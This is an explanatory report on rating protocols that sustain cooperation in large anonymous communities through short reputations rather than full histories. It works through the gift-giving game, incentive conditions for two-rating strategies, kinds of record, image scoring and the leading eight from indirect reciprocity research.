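# Rating protocols: sustaining cooperation with a short reputation instead of a full history

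## The cooperation problem and the parts of a rating protocol

A rating protocol is a set of rules for sustaining cooperation among many agents who seldom meet the same partner twice. Each agent carries one of a few labels. The rules specify how others should treat an agent with a given label, and the label moves up or down after each encounter based on a report. Seller scores on eBay and borrowers' credit ratings work roughly this way. Economists and engineers study rating protocols with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Evolutionary biologists study similar systems under the name indirect reciprocity, where someone other than the recipient returns the help.

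Online markets show why such rules are needed. In his survey *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) points out that a buyer and a seller on eBay may live thousands of miles apart and trade only once, and that courts intervene only in egregious cases. A seller who ships a shoddy product therefore has little to fear from the buyer he cheated, but more to fear from losing future buyers who hear about it.

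### The gift-giving game

Zhang, Park and van der Schaar (2011), in *Social Norms for Online Communities*, model the situation as a gift-giving game. One agent, the client, asks another, the server, for a service, such as an answer to a question, a file or some computing time. The server either fulfils the request or declines, and the client has no choice to make. Fulfilling the request costs the server c and gives the client b, with b larger than c. If the server declines, both get zero.

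The game repeats each period, with partners drawn again every time. Under uniform random matching, each agent receives exactly one request per period, which is equally likely to come from any other agent. An agent therefore plays twice in a period, once as client and once as server, usually with two different partners. This is why Zhang and colleagues prefer the gift-giving game to the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which two partners decide at the same moment whether to help each other. Someone who knows tax law, for example, rarely needs anything from the person who asks about tax.

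Declining always gives the server the higher payoff in the current period, because it saves the server c and nothing the client does can make up the difference. If every server declines, every agent gets zero. If every server fulfils, each agent gains b as a client and loses c as a server, for a payoff of b − c per period. This maximizes social welfare, the average payoff per agent per period. With b = 10 and c = 1, the maximum is 9, and each refusal reduces the total payoff by 9 to save the server 1.

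Prices could solve the problem too, since a client who gains 10 would be willing to pay more than 1. Zhang and colleagues don't use them because payments need an accounting system and may discourage people from taking part.

### Patience, equilibrium and the folk theorem

Without payments, only future payoffs can give a server a reason to cooperate, so it matters how much agents value the future. The discount factor β is the weight an agent puts on a payoff one period away, compared with the same payoff now. A fraction α of agents leaves at the end of each period, and newcomers replace them. Because an agent may not be around next period, its effective discount factor is δ = β(1 − α). If β = 0.8 and α = 0.1, then δ = 0.72, so ten units next period are worth 7.2 today, and ten units the period after are worth about 5.2.

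A strategy specifies an action for every situation that might arise. A set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent gains by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Theorists of repeated games usually also require the strategies to remain an equilibrium after any sequence of events, even if somebody has broken the rules. Otherwise, agents might be deterred by a threat that nobody would choose to carry out. "Always decline" also passes this stricter test, because serving only makes an agent worse off if nobody else will ever serve. Cooperation is thus never the only equilibrium, and any scheme for sustaining it has to get agents to settle on a cooperative equilibrium.

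Suppose two agents serve each other every period, and each plans to keep serving as long as both always have, and otherwise to decline forever. Refusing saves an agent 1 today but loses it 9 in every later period. At δ = 0.72, those later losses are worth 9 × 0.72/0.28, or about 23.1, so neither agent will refuse. The same calculation shows that the plan would sustain cooperation for any δ down to 0.1.

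Larger groups can do the same if everyone sees what everyone does. A strategy can then depend on the whole public history, the record of everything that has been public since the start of play, including who refused, when, and towards whom. Wolitzky shows that with perfect observation, the patience such threats require does not rise with the size of the group. The general result is the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. If players are patient enough and see one another's actions, almost any combination of payoffs can arise in some equilibrium, as long as the game can produce it and each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. The theorem also requires a mild technical condition on the set of possible payoffs. Fudenberg and Maskin gave the standard version in 1986, and in 1994, with Levine, they extended the result to noisy public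 signals.

The outcomes a community can sustain under the folk theorem include very unequal ones. *Social norms, cooperation and inequality* (Dal Bó, 2007) describes four agents who meet in random pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. One of them, the king, always defects. The three serfs cooperate with everybody, including the king, until somebody deviates from this pattern, after which everyone defects forever. The king earns 4 per period, and each serf earns a third of a unit on average. No serf gains by deviating if the discount factor is at least 0.9. A designer therefore still has to choose among the outcomes that a community can sustain.

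### Why full histories are hard to use

In a large population, a wronged client can do almost nothing alone to punish the offender. Suppose there are 1,000 agents with δ = 0.72, and a client who is refused service never serves the offender afterward. In any period, the chance that this client is the offender's server is 1 in 999. The offender's expected discounted loss is therefore about 0.026 units, compared with the 1 unit saved by refusing. Third parties have to punish offenders, so they need to know who the offenders are.

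Kandori (1992) showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* that agents can in principle sustain cooperation using only their personal experience. Each agent cooperates until somebody defects against it and from then on defects against everyone, so one defection spreads through the population and eventually hurts the agent who started it. However, Jindani (2019) observes in *Community enforcement using modal actions* that a single mistake also sets the whole population defecting, and it never recovers. Ellison later found variants that tolerate rare mistakes, but Wolitzky gives two further reasons to doubt that personal experience is enough. First, defection takes longer to spread through a larger population, so for any fixed patience there is a population size beyond which the threat no longer deters. Second, if each agent has even a small independent chance of being someone who always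 defects, average payoffs in a large anonymous population fall close to those of universal defection, however patient the other agents are. Wolitzky concludes that when the population is effectively infinite and partners change at random, agents need some information about their current partner.

The public history would supply that information, but it would also contain far more than agents need. With 1,000 agents, it grows by 1,000 entries every period, without limit. If a tenth of the members leave each period, fewer than one in ten of the founders remain after 22 periods, and before long most entries concern agents who have left. Somebody also has to observe all these dealings between strangers. Jindani, who has a medium-sized town in mind, adds that it may not even be clear when the game began.

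Interpreting the history is even harder, because a refusal may be an offence or a punishment. Suppose Ann declined Ben's request last week. She did her duty and deserves good treatment if Ben had been cheating people, but otherwise she is the cheat. Ben's own last act was to decline a request from Carla, so judging Ann requires knowing whether Carla deserved that refusal, which depends on what Carla did to Dev, and so on. Jindani notes that the information needed grows over time without bound. Every agent must also work through this chain correctly, and reach the same verdict as everyone else, before deciding whether to answer one small request.

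### Ratings in place of histories

A rating protocol stores each participant's current rating and discards the history behind it. It has three parts. The first is a finite set of ratings, usually numbered from 0 up to some L, with the same starting rating for every newcomer. The second is a recommended strategy, which can be written as a small table with an entry of "fulfil" or "decline" for each combination of the server's and client's ratings. The third is an update rule, which determines the server's new rating from its old rating, the client's rating and the report of what the server did.

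The smallest useful protocol has two ratings, 1 for good and 0 for bad, and newcomers start at 1. Servers should fulfil requests from clients rated 1 and decline requests from clients rated 0. A server's rating next period is 1 if its reported action matches this recommendation and 0 if it does not. If Ben's rating was 0 when he came to Ann, the recommended action was to decline, and an accurate report that she did so leaves her at 1. The next agent to meet Ann sees her rating of 1 and doesn't need to know anything about Ben, Carla or Dev, because the update rule was applied to each of those cases when it arose.

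Within a period, events run in a fixed order in the model of Zhang and colleagues:

1. Agents send out their requests, and the random draw matches each client with a server.
2. Each server sees its client's rating and fulfils or declines.
3. Each client reports what its server did. With probability ε the report is wrong: a service goes down as a refusal, or a refusal as a service.
4. The update rule assigns new ratings, and each agent learns its own.
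5. A fraction α of the agents leaves, and the same number of newcomers arrives with the starting rating.

A server's action today changes only its own rating, and this affects the server next period at the earliest, when it is the client of a different agent. A protocol is sustainable if, given this delay and these errors, no agent gains by disobeying it when all the others obey.

An agent now needs to know only its own rating, its client's rating and the table. Ahn and Suominen (1999), in *Word-of-Mouth Communication and Community Enforcement*, call this local information processing: a pair's actions depend only on their own two ratings. They also point out that somebody must collect the reports, revise the ratings and show them to the right people, as the private judges of medieval trade fairs did for merchants and as credit bureaus do now. The protocol moves record-keeping from the agents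 to a third party, whom the agents must be able to trust.

### From labels to a design problem

Kandori's 1992 paper gives the general form of the idea in its second main result, a folk theorem in which each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates the labels systematically. As Jindani describes the construction, the labels count the periods of punishment an agent still has to undergo, and an agent who fails to punish a labelled partner gets a label too. *Social Norms and Random Matching Games* (Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, 1995) develops a parallel theory with "status levels", using what Dal Bó describes as a weaker notion of equilibrium. Jindani credits Sugden with a simpler version of Kandori's result in 1986. Kandori called the question of how a real community would produce and transmit the labels perhaps the most important one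 his paper left unanswered.

Writers have never agreed on the terminology. Some call the label a reputation, record, state or standing. "Social norm" means the whole protocol in some papers and only the recommended strategy in others.

These early theorems concern agents whose discount factor is close to 1. A platform operator cannot choose how patient its users are, and some of their reports are wrong. From about 2011, a group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) started from these conditions. Zhang and colleagues take patience, turnover and the error rate as given and look for the sustainable protocol with the highest social welfare. In *Socially-Optimal Design of Service Exchange Platforms with Imperfect Monitoring*, Xiao and van der Schaar (2013) point out that folk theorems establish which payoffs are achievable without showing how to achieve them, and give no figure for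 how patient agents must be. Earlier, in *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, Dellarocas (2003) analysed eBay-like feedback with a fixed chance of error. His model has a single long-lived seller facing buyers who each stay for one period, whereas in the UCLA models everyone stays on and plays both roles.

### A community in numbers

Zhang and colleagues drew most of their figures for one set of values and let the cost of service vary. With the cost set at 1, their community looks like this:

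| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the client | b | 10 |
| Cost to the server | c | 1 |
| Discount factor | β | 0.8 |
| Turnover per period | α | 0.1 |
| Report error | ε | 0.2 |

Serving takes little from the server compared with what the recipient gains, which favours cooperation. Most of the other parameters make it harder. An agent stays for ten periods on average and gives next period a weight of only 0.72. One report in five is wrong, so an agent who serves has a 20 per cent chance of a bad report and one who refuses has an 80 per cent chance. The unforgiving plan that worked well for two agents who saw each other's actions fails here. If the pair relied on these reports and stopped for ever at the first bad one, cooperation would last less than three periods on average, even if both always served.

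Xiao and van der Schaar mention two ordinary sources of such errors. A client may be unable to judge the service, such as a translation into a language they cannot read, or the report may get lost on the way. The client is honest in both cases, and clients who lie for gain are a separate problem.

### Incentives and hidden types

A seller's score on eBay can reduce moral hazard by deterring sellers who could ship good products but are tempted not to. It can also reduce adverse selection by helping buyers find out which sellers are honest or competent. Dellarocas calls these two functions discipline and learning. Rating protocols in the line from Kandori to the UCLA group are built for discipline.

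In the community above, all agents have the same costs and patience, so a low rating can't reveal a hidden type. If everyone obeys the two-rating protocol, every agent with rating 0 got there through a faulty report. Servers should still refuse to serve these agents, because the prospect of losing a period's service keeps everyone else obedient. An operator who took the low ratings as evidence of bad character and expelled these agents would lose members who had done nothing wrong.

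Dellarocas argues that ignoring hidden types is reasonable in online retail, where the seller's action is simple (ship or don't ship), costs are fairly standard, and most of the remaining uncertainty comes from things like damage in the post. It is less reasonable for translators, whose skill varies a lot. A translator's poor rating may reflect laziness, a faulty report or a weak command of the language, and the threat of a lower rating can deter only the laziness.

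## Building and checking a protocol with two ratings

The two-rating protocol described above, in which servers refuse only clients rated 0, is sustainable in the example community, but a slightly different one does better. Showing both requires working out how many agents hold each rating, how much more an agent earns with a 1 than with a 0, and whether that difference outweighs the cost of serving. Zhang and colleagues set up the calculation for any finite number of ratings, and with two it needs only arithmetic.

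The ratings and the update rule stay as they were, and the designer chooses only the recommended strategy.

### How many agents hold each rating

A tenth of the agents leave at the end of each period, and one in five of those who stay receives a false report. If everybody obeys, the share of agents who start the next period with a rating of 0 is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, or (1 − α)ε in general. The other 0.82 consists of 0.72 who stayed and received an accurate report, and 0.10 who have just arrived.

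These long-run shares do not depend on the community's starting ratings, because one period in which everyone obeys brings the share of 0s to 18 per cent whatever ratings people held before. The shares also do not depend on the recommended strategy, because clients misreport a refusal as often as a service. If everyone obeyed a recommendation never to serve, 18 per cent of members would still be rated 0.

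Zhang and colleagues assume a population so large that one agent acting alone does not change the shares either. In a community of 1,000, a single agent's rating changes the share by a tenth of a percentage point, so the assumption causes little error there. *Strategic Learning and Robust Protocol Design for Online Communities with Selfish Users* (2011) sets up the same gift-giving game for a finite number of users.

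### Sixteen possible strategies

A recommended strategy covers four situations, since the server may hold a 0 or a 1 and so may the client. It fits in a matrix with a row for each server rating and a column for each client rating, where F stands for fulfil and D for decline. The strategy of serving only clients rated 1 looks like this:

| | Client rated 0 | Client rated 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Server rated 0** | D | F |
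| **Server rated 1** | D | F |

This strategy is written on one line as DF/DF, with the row for servers rated 0 first. A strategy has four entries with two options each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible strategies, from FF/FF, where everyone serves everyone, to DD/DD, where nobody serves anybody.

If agents obey, average welfare is the net benefit of 9 from each service times the share of matches where the matrix has an F. Partners meet at random, so two agents rated 1 meet in 0.82 × 0.82 = 67.2 per cent of matches. A server rated 1 meets a client rated 0 in 14.8 per cent, and the reverse happens equally often. Two agents rated 0 meet in the remaining 3.2 per cent. Average welfare is therefore 0.82 × 9 = 7.38 under DF/DF and 9, the maximum, under FF/FF.

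### The incentive test

These welfare figures hold only if agents want to follow the protocol. A server who should fulfil a request gives up 1 unit of payoff now if it serves, and has a rating of 1 next period with probability 0.8. If it refuses, it keeps that unit, but has a rating of 1 next period only if the report is wrong, which has probability 0.2. Serving therefore raises the probability of a rating of 1 by 0.6, which is 1 − 2ε.

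Let V(1) and V(0) be the total discounted payoff that an obedient agent can expect when it starts a period with a 1 or a 0. The difference V(1) − V(0) is the rating gap. A server gains nothing by refusing if

δ(1 − 2ε)[V(1) − V(0)] ≥ c.

The left side is the expected future loss from refusing once, and the right side is what refusing saves today. In the example community, δ(1 − 2ε) is 0.72 × 0.6 = 0.432, so the rating gap must be at least 1/0.432, or about 2.31.

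A server who should decline faces a much weaker condition, in which the left side only has to be at least −c. Serving when the recommendation is to decline costs the server 1 and makes a rating of 0 more likely, so nobody does it as long as a rating of 1 is worth at least as much as a rating of 0. Agents are therefore willing to carry out punishments, because declining saves the cost of serving and protects their own rating.

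With two ratings, the rating gap is simple to find, because an obedient agent has an 80 per cent chance of holding a 1 next period whatever its current rating. Two obedient agents with different ratings therefore differ only in their expected payoff this period. Under DF/DF, an agent rated 1 always gets service, worth 10, and as a server incurs a cost of 1 whenever its client is rated 1, so its expected payoff is 10 − 0.82 = 9.18. An agent rated 0 never gets service and has the same expected cost, so its expected payoff is −0.82. The gap is 10, which equals b, and DF/DF passes the test comfortably, since 0.432 × 10 = 4.32 ≥ 1.

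For simplicity, Zhang and colleagues check incentives only at the long-run shares. With two ratings this check is enough, because a server's decision depends on next period's shares, which are 18 and 82 per cent whenever everyone else obeys today. The result is therefore the same in the community's first period and after an outbreak of disobedience.

### Why it is enough to check one deviation

The test compares obeying with disobeying once and then obeying again. There are infinitely many more elaborate plans an agent could follow, such as refusing for three periods in a row, serving only when it holds a 0, or never serving again. We don't need to check these plans because, by the one-shot deviation principle, if no single act of disobedience benefits an agent, no combination of them does either. Ray, in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, traces the result to David Blackwell's 1965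 work on dynamic programming, a method for solving decisions made in stages.

The proof works backwards from the end of a plan. *Summary of Lecture 2*, from a game theory course at the London School of Economics, considers a player called Sally who has found a series of deviations that beats her original strategy. We can replace the last deviation with what she was supposed to do. If her gain disappears, that deviation was profitable on its own. If it doesn't, the shorter plan is also profitable, and we can repeat the test on its last deviation. Eventually this finds a deviation that is profitable by itself. So if a designer has shown that no such deviation exists, Sally's plan cannot exist either.

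Plans that go on forever have no last deviation, so discounting is essential here. At δ = 0.72, a payoff 20 periods away has about 0.14 per cent of its present weight. Sally can therefore cut her plan off at some distant date and lose less than half of her gain, so the finite plan still leaves her better off. Without discounting, the principle can fail. In the lecture notes' example, a person chooses between a and b forever and receives 1 if she picks a infinitely many times, and 0 otherwise. Always choosing b is a mistake, but switching to a in any single period doesn't help. Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, calls the condition that excludes such cases continuity at infinity, meaning that events in the distant future matter relatively little.

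Under DF/DF, an agent that starts with a 1 and always obeys can expect a discounted total of 27.6. If it instead never serves anyone, a plan the single-deviation test had already shown to be unprofitable, its total falls to 17.9. It still holds a 1 in about 31 per cent of later periods, because it obeys by accident when its client is rated 0 and false reports sometimes hide its disobedience.

### Testing all sixteen

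The same steps give the rating gap and the welfare of every strategy. In the table, the incentive is 0.432 times the rating gap. A strategy in which anyone serves needs an incentive of at least 1.

| Strategy (server rated 0 / server rated 1) | Rating gap | Incentive | Welfare if obeyed | Sustainable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FF/FF | 0 | 0 | 9.00 | No |
| DF/FF | 1.62 | 0.70 | 8.71 | No |
| FF/DF | 8.38 | 3.62 | 7.67 | Yes |
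| FD/FF | −2.62 | −1.13 | 7.67 | No |
| DF/DF | 10.00 | 4.32 | 7.38 | Yes |
| DD/FF | −1.00 | −0.43 | 7.38 | No |
| FD/DF | 5.76 | 2.49 | 6.34 | Yes |
| DD/DF | 7.38 | 3.19 | 6.05 | Yes |
| FF/FD | −7.38 | −3.19 | 2.95 | No |
| DF/FD | −5.76 | −2.49 | 2.66 | No |
| FF/DD | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.62 | No |
| FD/FD | −10.00 | −4.32 | 1.62 | No |
| DF/DD | 2.62 | 1.13 | 1.33 | Yes |
| DD/FD | −8.38 | −3.62 | 1.33 | No |
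| FD/DD | −1.62 | −0.70 | 0.29 | No |
| DD/DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

FF/FF has the highest welfare but treats both ratings alike, so nobody has a reason to care which one they hold. This partly explains why welfare stays below b − c whenever reports contain errors, which Zhang and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1. Reaching b − c would require serving every client, including those rated 0 because of false reports, and then a 0 would no longer be a punishment.

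DF/FF is the smallest departure from that. A server declines only if it and its client are both rated 0, which happens in about 3 per cent of matches. A client rated 0 therefore misses out only when it meets a server rated 0. It loses 0.18 × 10 = 1.8 on average, and saves 0.18 by declining to serve other agents rated 0. The gap is 1.62, so the incentive is 0.432 × 1.62 = 0.70. This is less than the 1 that an agent gives up by serving, so the strategy fails. An agent that never served would expect a total of 32.3, compared with 31.3 for an obedient one. If every agent stopped serving, welfare would be 0 instead of 8.71.

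Changing the error rate of the reports would not make DF/FF work at this cost. When errors are rare, few servers hold a 0, and only those servers refuse anyone. When errors are common, more servers hold a 0, but the reports are a less reliable sign of who served. With the other parameters unchanged, the incentive peaks at 0.73, still short of 1, when a quarter of the reports are wrong.

The best sustainable strategy is FF/DF, in which a server declines only when it is rated 1 and the client is rated 0. An agent rated 1 earns 9.18 per period, as under DF/DF. An agent rated 0 gets service only from the 18 per cent of servers also rated 0 and must serve every client, so it earns 1.8 − 1 = 0.8. The gap between them is 8.38, the incentive is 3.62, and welfare is (1 − 0.18 × 0.82) × 9 = 7.67.

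The improvement of 0.29 over DF/DF comes entirely from matches between two agents rated 0, who now help each other. Agents rated 0 have heavier duties than agents rated 1, but they accept these duties because serving gives them an 80 per cent chance of returning to 1.

The incentive of 3.62 is also the most that a single unusual request could cost before the server would rather refuse it and risk its rating. If the other requests still cost 1, the server will therefore fulfill an occasional request that costs three times as much.

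### How the best strategy depends on the cost

Only four of the sixteen strategies can be best, whatever the cost and benefit of service. Suppose a strategy passes the test and includes some service but has a D in the column for clients rated 1. Changing this D to an F adds service, which raises welfare. It also widens the rating gap, because the benefit goes to agents rated 1. If the servers hold a 0, the cost falls on agents rated 0 and widens the gap further. If the servers hold a 1, the cost falls on the same group that receives the benefit, but the benefit is larger. Both kinds of server face the same test, since each moves to a 1 or a 0 next period, so with a wider gap the changed strategy still passes.

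The best strategy with any service at all therefore has an F everywhere in the column for clients rated 1, and the designer only has to decide who refuses clients rated 0. If nobody does, the gap is zero. This leaves three cooperative strategies plus universal refusal. Zhang and colleagues' Proposition 4 gives the range of c/b in which each is best, and at the example's patience, turnover and error rate the ranges are as follows:

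| | 0 refuses 0 | 1 refuses 0 | All refuse 0 | All refuse all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Server rated 0** | D F | F F | D F | D D |
| **Server rated 1** | F F | D F | D F | D D |
| **Best when c/b is** | up to 0.072 | 0.072 to 0.384 | 0.384 to 0.432 | above 0.432 |
| **Share of maximum welfare** | 96.8% | 85.2% | 82% | 0% |

Substituting the rating gap into the incentive test gives each limit. Let z = (1 − α)ε be the share of agents rated 0, and let k = δ(1 − 2ε). In the example, z = 0.18 and k = 0.432.

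- If only servers rated 0 refuse clients rated 0, the gap is z(b − c), and the test holds up to c/b = kz/(1 + kz).
- If only servers rated 1 refuse them, the gap is b − z(b − c), and the limit is k(1 − z)/(1 − kz).
- If all servers refuse them, the gap is b, and the limit is k.

The proposition assumes that z lies between 0 and one half, so that agents rated 1 are in the majority.

With b = 10, the limits correspond to costs of 0.72, 3.84 and 4.32. A designer should therefore use the mildest punishment that still makes serving worthwhile. The community with c = 1 is not far above the first limit. If serving cost 0.7, the protocol could limit refusals to cases where both sides had a rating of 0, and welfare would be 96.8 per cent of its maximum.

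Welfare drops abruptly at the last limit. If serving costs 4.3, the best protocol gives each agent 4.67 per period on average. At a cost of 4.4, the only sustainable two-rating protocol is one where nobody serves. The plots in Zhang, Park and van der Schaar (2012), *Designing Social Norm Based Incentive Schemes to Sustain Cooperation in a Large Community*, show this drop for the same parameters. An operator who watches average payoffs as costs rise would get little warning before cooperation becomes unsustainable.

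### When any cooperation is possible

Proposition 1 also answers a more basic question, which is whether any protocol of this type, with however many ratings, can sustain some cooperation. On the positive side, it is enough that

c/b ≤ β(1 − α)(1 − 2ε),

because then the strategy in which all servers refuse clients rated 0 passes the test. Welfare is at least 1 − (1 − α)ε of the maximum, or 82 per cent in the example.

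The condition multiplies patience, the chance of staying and the accuracy of reports, so reducing any one of them lowers the highest cost the protocol can support. In the example, the product is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.432. Doubling the error rate to 0.4 would cut it to 0.144, which is still enough for a cost-benefit ratio of 0.1. At that ratio, the highest error rate the protocol can tolerate is about 0.43.

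Zhang and colleagues derive a condition that rules out cooperation by bounding the payoff gap between two ratings, however many ratings the protocol uses. An agent's payoff in one period is between −c and b, so two agents' payoffs in that period differ by at most b + c. Part of a difference in ratings can carry over from one period to the next, with a weight of at most δ(1 − ε), so the total gap cannot exceed (b + c)/(1 − δ(1 − ε)). If δ(1 − 2ε) times this bound is below c, nobody will ever serve.

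In the example community, this second condition excludes nothing, because the bound on the incentive is about 1.02 × (b + c), which is always more than c. It takes effect only in harsher conditions. If β were 0.3, some cooperation would be possible at cost-benefit ratios up to 0.162 and none above 0.26, but Proposition 1 would not settle the range in between. Proposition 4 settles it for two ratings, since no service is sustainable at ratios above β(1 − α)(1 − 2ε).

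Without report errors, every obedient agent keeps a 1, the punishment never has to be carried out, and welfare reaches its maximum of b − c as long as c/b is at most δ. With b = 10 and c = 1, δ must be at least 0.1. Strangers who see one accurate digit about each other therefore need exactly as much patience as two permanent partners who watch each other and stop cooperating forever after one refusal. Zhang and colleagues show that two ratings are enough for welfare to approach b − c as patience rises towards 1 and turnover and errors fall towards 0. Welfare falls to 0 if agents do not care about the future, if everyone leaves after one period, or if reports are no better than coin flips.

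### Why the problem is small enough to solve

A designer can solve the two-rating problem by going through every case, as the table of sixteen does. An optimum always exists, because the list is finite and universal refusal is always sustainable. Checking a strategy requires only one rating gap and one comparison with c. Strategies based on the full public history can't be checked case by case like this, because each one must specify what to do after every possible history. With ten agents whose actions are public, there are 1,024 possible histories after one period and more than a million after two.

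The advantage shrinks quickly as designers add ratings, since three ratings allow 512 strategies and four allow 65,536. It also shrinks if the recommendation may depend on how many agents hold each rating. Xiao and van der Schaar study such strategies and find it hard to work out what the best one looks like.

As long as the other agents ignore older events, a server has no reason to look beyond the two ratings and the matrix, even if it could. Its future treatment depends only on its next rating, which depends only on how today's report compares with today's recommendation.

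In the earlier protocols of Kandori and of Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, a server's action depends only on the client's rating, as it does under DF/DF. Zhang and colleagues treat these protocols as a special case. In the example, the increase from 7.38 to 7.67 comes from also using the server's own rating. *Game-Theoretic Design of Optimal Two-Sided Rating Protocols for Service Exchange Dilemma* (2017) uses the same structure for crowdsourcing, where people hand out small jobs online. It gives each user a rating of 0 or 1 and bases the recommendation on both users' ratings, but the server chooses between high and low effort.

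The designer needs more information than the agents do. Choosing between FF/DF and DF/DF requires estimates of b, c, β, α and ε. Small errors in these estimates matter little when the incentive is 3.62 and the cost is 1, but they matter a great deal when the incentive is close to the cost.

### Signs of a failed design

DF/FF fails because it punishes too rarely, which leaves the rating gap too small to outweigh c. DD/FF fails because it rewards a poor rating. Under its rule, members with a good rating serve everyone and members with a poor rating may not serve, much as a platform suspends badly rated sellers. The suspended members still receive service from 82 per cent of the community and no longer bear the cost of serving, so they earn 1 unit more per period than members in good standing. Suspension works as a punishment when members profit from serving, but here they lose by it.

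The opposite failure is a protocol that agents obey but that punishes so many of them that little cooperation is left. DF/DD passes the test with an incentive of 1.13, so no agent gains by disobeying. Servers rated 0 serve clients rated 1 to regain a rating of 1, but servers rated 1 serve nobody. Most requests go unanswered, and welfare is 1.33 out of a possible 9. Sustainability alone is therefore a poor measure of a protocol.

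Report errors can produce the same result under a sensible strategy. If 40 per cent of reports were wrong, FF/DF would narrowly fail the test, with an incentive of 0.97, and the designer would have to use DF/DF instead. DF/DF would pass with 1.44, but 36 per cent of agents would be rated 0 at any time. Welfare would be 5.76, a loss of more than a third of the possible gains even though everyone obeyed.

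An operator can also monitor the share of agents rated 0, which should be about 18 per cent under DF/DF. If every agent stopped serving, the share would settle near 47 per cent, more than an obedient community could produce at any error rate up to one half. A share of 25 per cent is harder to interpret, because some agents may have begun to refuse or 28 per cent of reports may be wrong instead of 20.

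## Choosing what the rating records

The update rule in the two-rating protocol compares what a server did with what it should have done for that client, so the record keeper needs both a report of the server's action and the client's rating at the time. Most platforms would find it easier to record only the action. Whether that is enough to sustain cooperation depends on what happens to an agent who punishes a client by refusing service.

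### One refusal under three kinds of record

Suppose Ann is rated 1 and Ben is rated 0. Ben asks Ann for help, and she declines, as the recommended strategy requires. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, distinguish three kinds of record according to what can affect Ann's new rating, apart from her old one:

- **First-order record:** only Ann's own action counts. She refused, so her rating falls, whoever Ben is.
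- **Second-order record:** Ben's action towards Ann counts too. If Ben also refused Ann in the same encounter, the update rule can excuse her, but it cannot use Ben's rating.
- **Interdependent record:** Ben's rating may count as well. Ann keeps her 1 because Ben held a 0.

Biologists use some of the same words differently. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* (2021) explains that, in their usage, a second-order rule considers the recipient's reputation and a third-order rule also considers the donor's. In this report's terms, both are interdependent records.

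In the gift-giving game, the client makes no choice, so Ben takes no action toward Ann that a second-order record could include. The second-order record differs from the first-order one only when both partners act in the same encounter.

A first-order record fails to sustain cooperation in the example community. Suppose a reported service leads to a rating of 1, a reported refusal leads to a 0, and the recommended strategy is DF/DF, under which servers refuse clients rated 0. Everybody serves agents rated 1 and nobody serves agents rated 0, so the rating gap is still 10. If Ben is rated 0, refusing him gains Ann 1, but it also lowers her chance of holding a 1 next period by 0.6, which reduces her expected payoff by 4.32. She loses 3.32 by refusing, so she will help him instead. If all servers reason this way, clients rated 0 get the same service as everybody else, the gap disappears, and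 no server has a reason to help anyone.

Changing the size of the punishment does not solve this. Under this rule, helping is worth 0.432 times the rating gap whoever the client is, so a server prefers to help everyone if the gap exceeds 2.31 and no one if it is smaller. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) shows that, in general, helping must improve the server's prospects by more than c wherever the strategy recommends help, and by less than c wherever it recommends refusal. A first-order rule with two ratings cannot meet both conditions, because helping improves the server's prospects by the same amount for both kinds of client.

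Even if everyone obeyed out of a sense of duty, average welfare would fall from 7.38 to 5.48. Servers who punish would get bad ratings, other servers would then punish them, and the share of agents rated 1 would fall from 82 to 61 per cent.

### Image scoring and the objections to it

The best-known first-order record comes from biology. In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998), every player starts with a score of 0, gains a point for helping and loses a point for refusing. Each player's strategy is a number k, and the player helps anyone whose score is at least k, so a player with a very low k helps everybody and one with a very high k helps nobody.

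Nowak and Sigmund's simulation had 100 players and 125 random encounters per generation. Helping gave the recipient a benefit of 1 at a cost of 0.1 to the helper. Players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring inherited the strategy but not the score. After 150 generations, almost everyone used k = 0, which means helping anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused. Nowak and Sigmund also derived a condition for cooperation, that the probability of knowing a recipient's score must exceed the cost-to-benefit ratio, c/b.

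This success did not last under mutation, which gave each offspring a one-in-a-thousand chance of adopting a random strategy. The population then cycled endlessly. Players who discriminated between good and bad scores gave way, through random drift, to players who helped everyone. Defectors spread among these generous players, and discriminators eventually displaced the defectors.

Leimar and Hammerstein questioned the idea because, as in Ann's case, a player who refuses somebody with a low score damages their own score and gets nothing in return. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003) showed in *A tale of two defectors* that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once players make errors. Errors ensure that some players always have bad scores, so other players keep having to decide whether to punish them.

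A designer can make a first-order record work by making servers exactly indifferent between helping and refusing. Under "generous scoring", a rule that Glynatsi and colleagues credit to Schmid and others, a refusal lowers the rating only some of the time. In the example community, lowering it after 23 per cent of reported refusals makes servers indifferent, so DF/DF is an equilibrium. If everybody followed DF/DF, 95 per cent of agents would hold a 1 and welfare would be 8.57, above the 7.67 of the best two-rating protocol in the previous section.

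This equilibrium is fragile, however, because a server who ignores ratings and helps everybody earns as much as one who obeys them. If a tenth of the servers do so, clients rated 0 get some service, the rating gap falls from 10 to 9, and every server strictly prefers to refuse. Many theorists therefore require strict equilibria, in which each agent would lose something by departing from its strategy.

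### Standing and the leading eight

Sugden's 1986 idea of standing avoids the problem by excusing justified refusals. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it by failing to help someone in good standing. Refusing someone who lacks good standing does not hurt the refuser's own standing, a contrast with image scoring drawn in the review *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*. Ann therefore keeps her rating. Panchanathan and Boyd found that cooperation based on standing survives errors, though it requires more information than image scoring.

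Ohtsuki and Iwasa then searched all the rules of this type. With two ratings, an update rule assigns a new rating to each of the eight combinations of the donor's rating, the recipient's rating and the donor's action, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Combining these with the 16 recommended strategies gives 4,096 candidates. Eight of them, now called the leading eight, keep cooperation high despite errors and are evolutionarily stable, meaning that a rare player who uses another strategy earns less than the rest.

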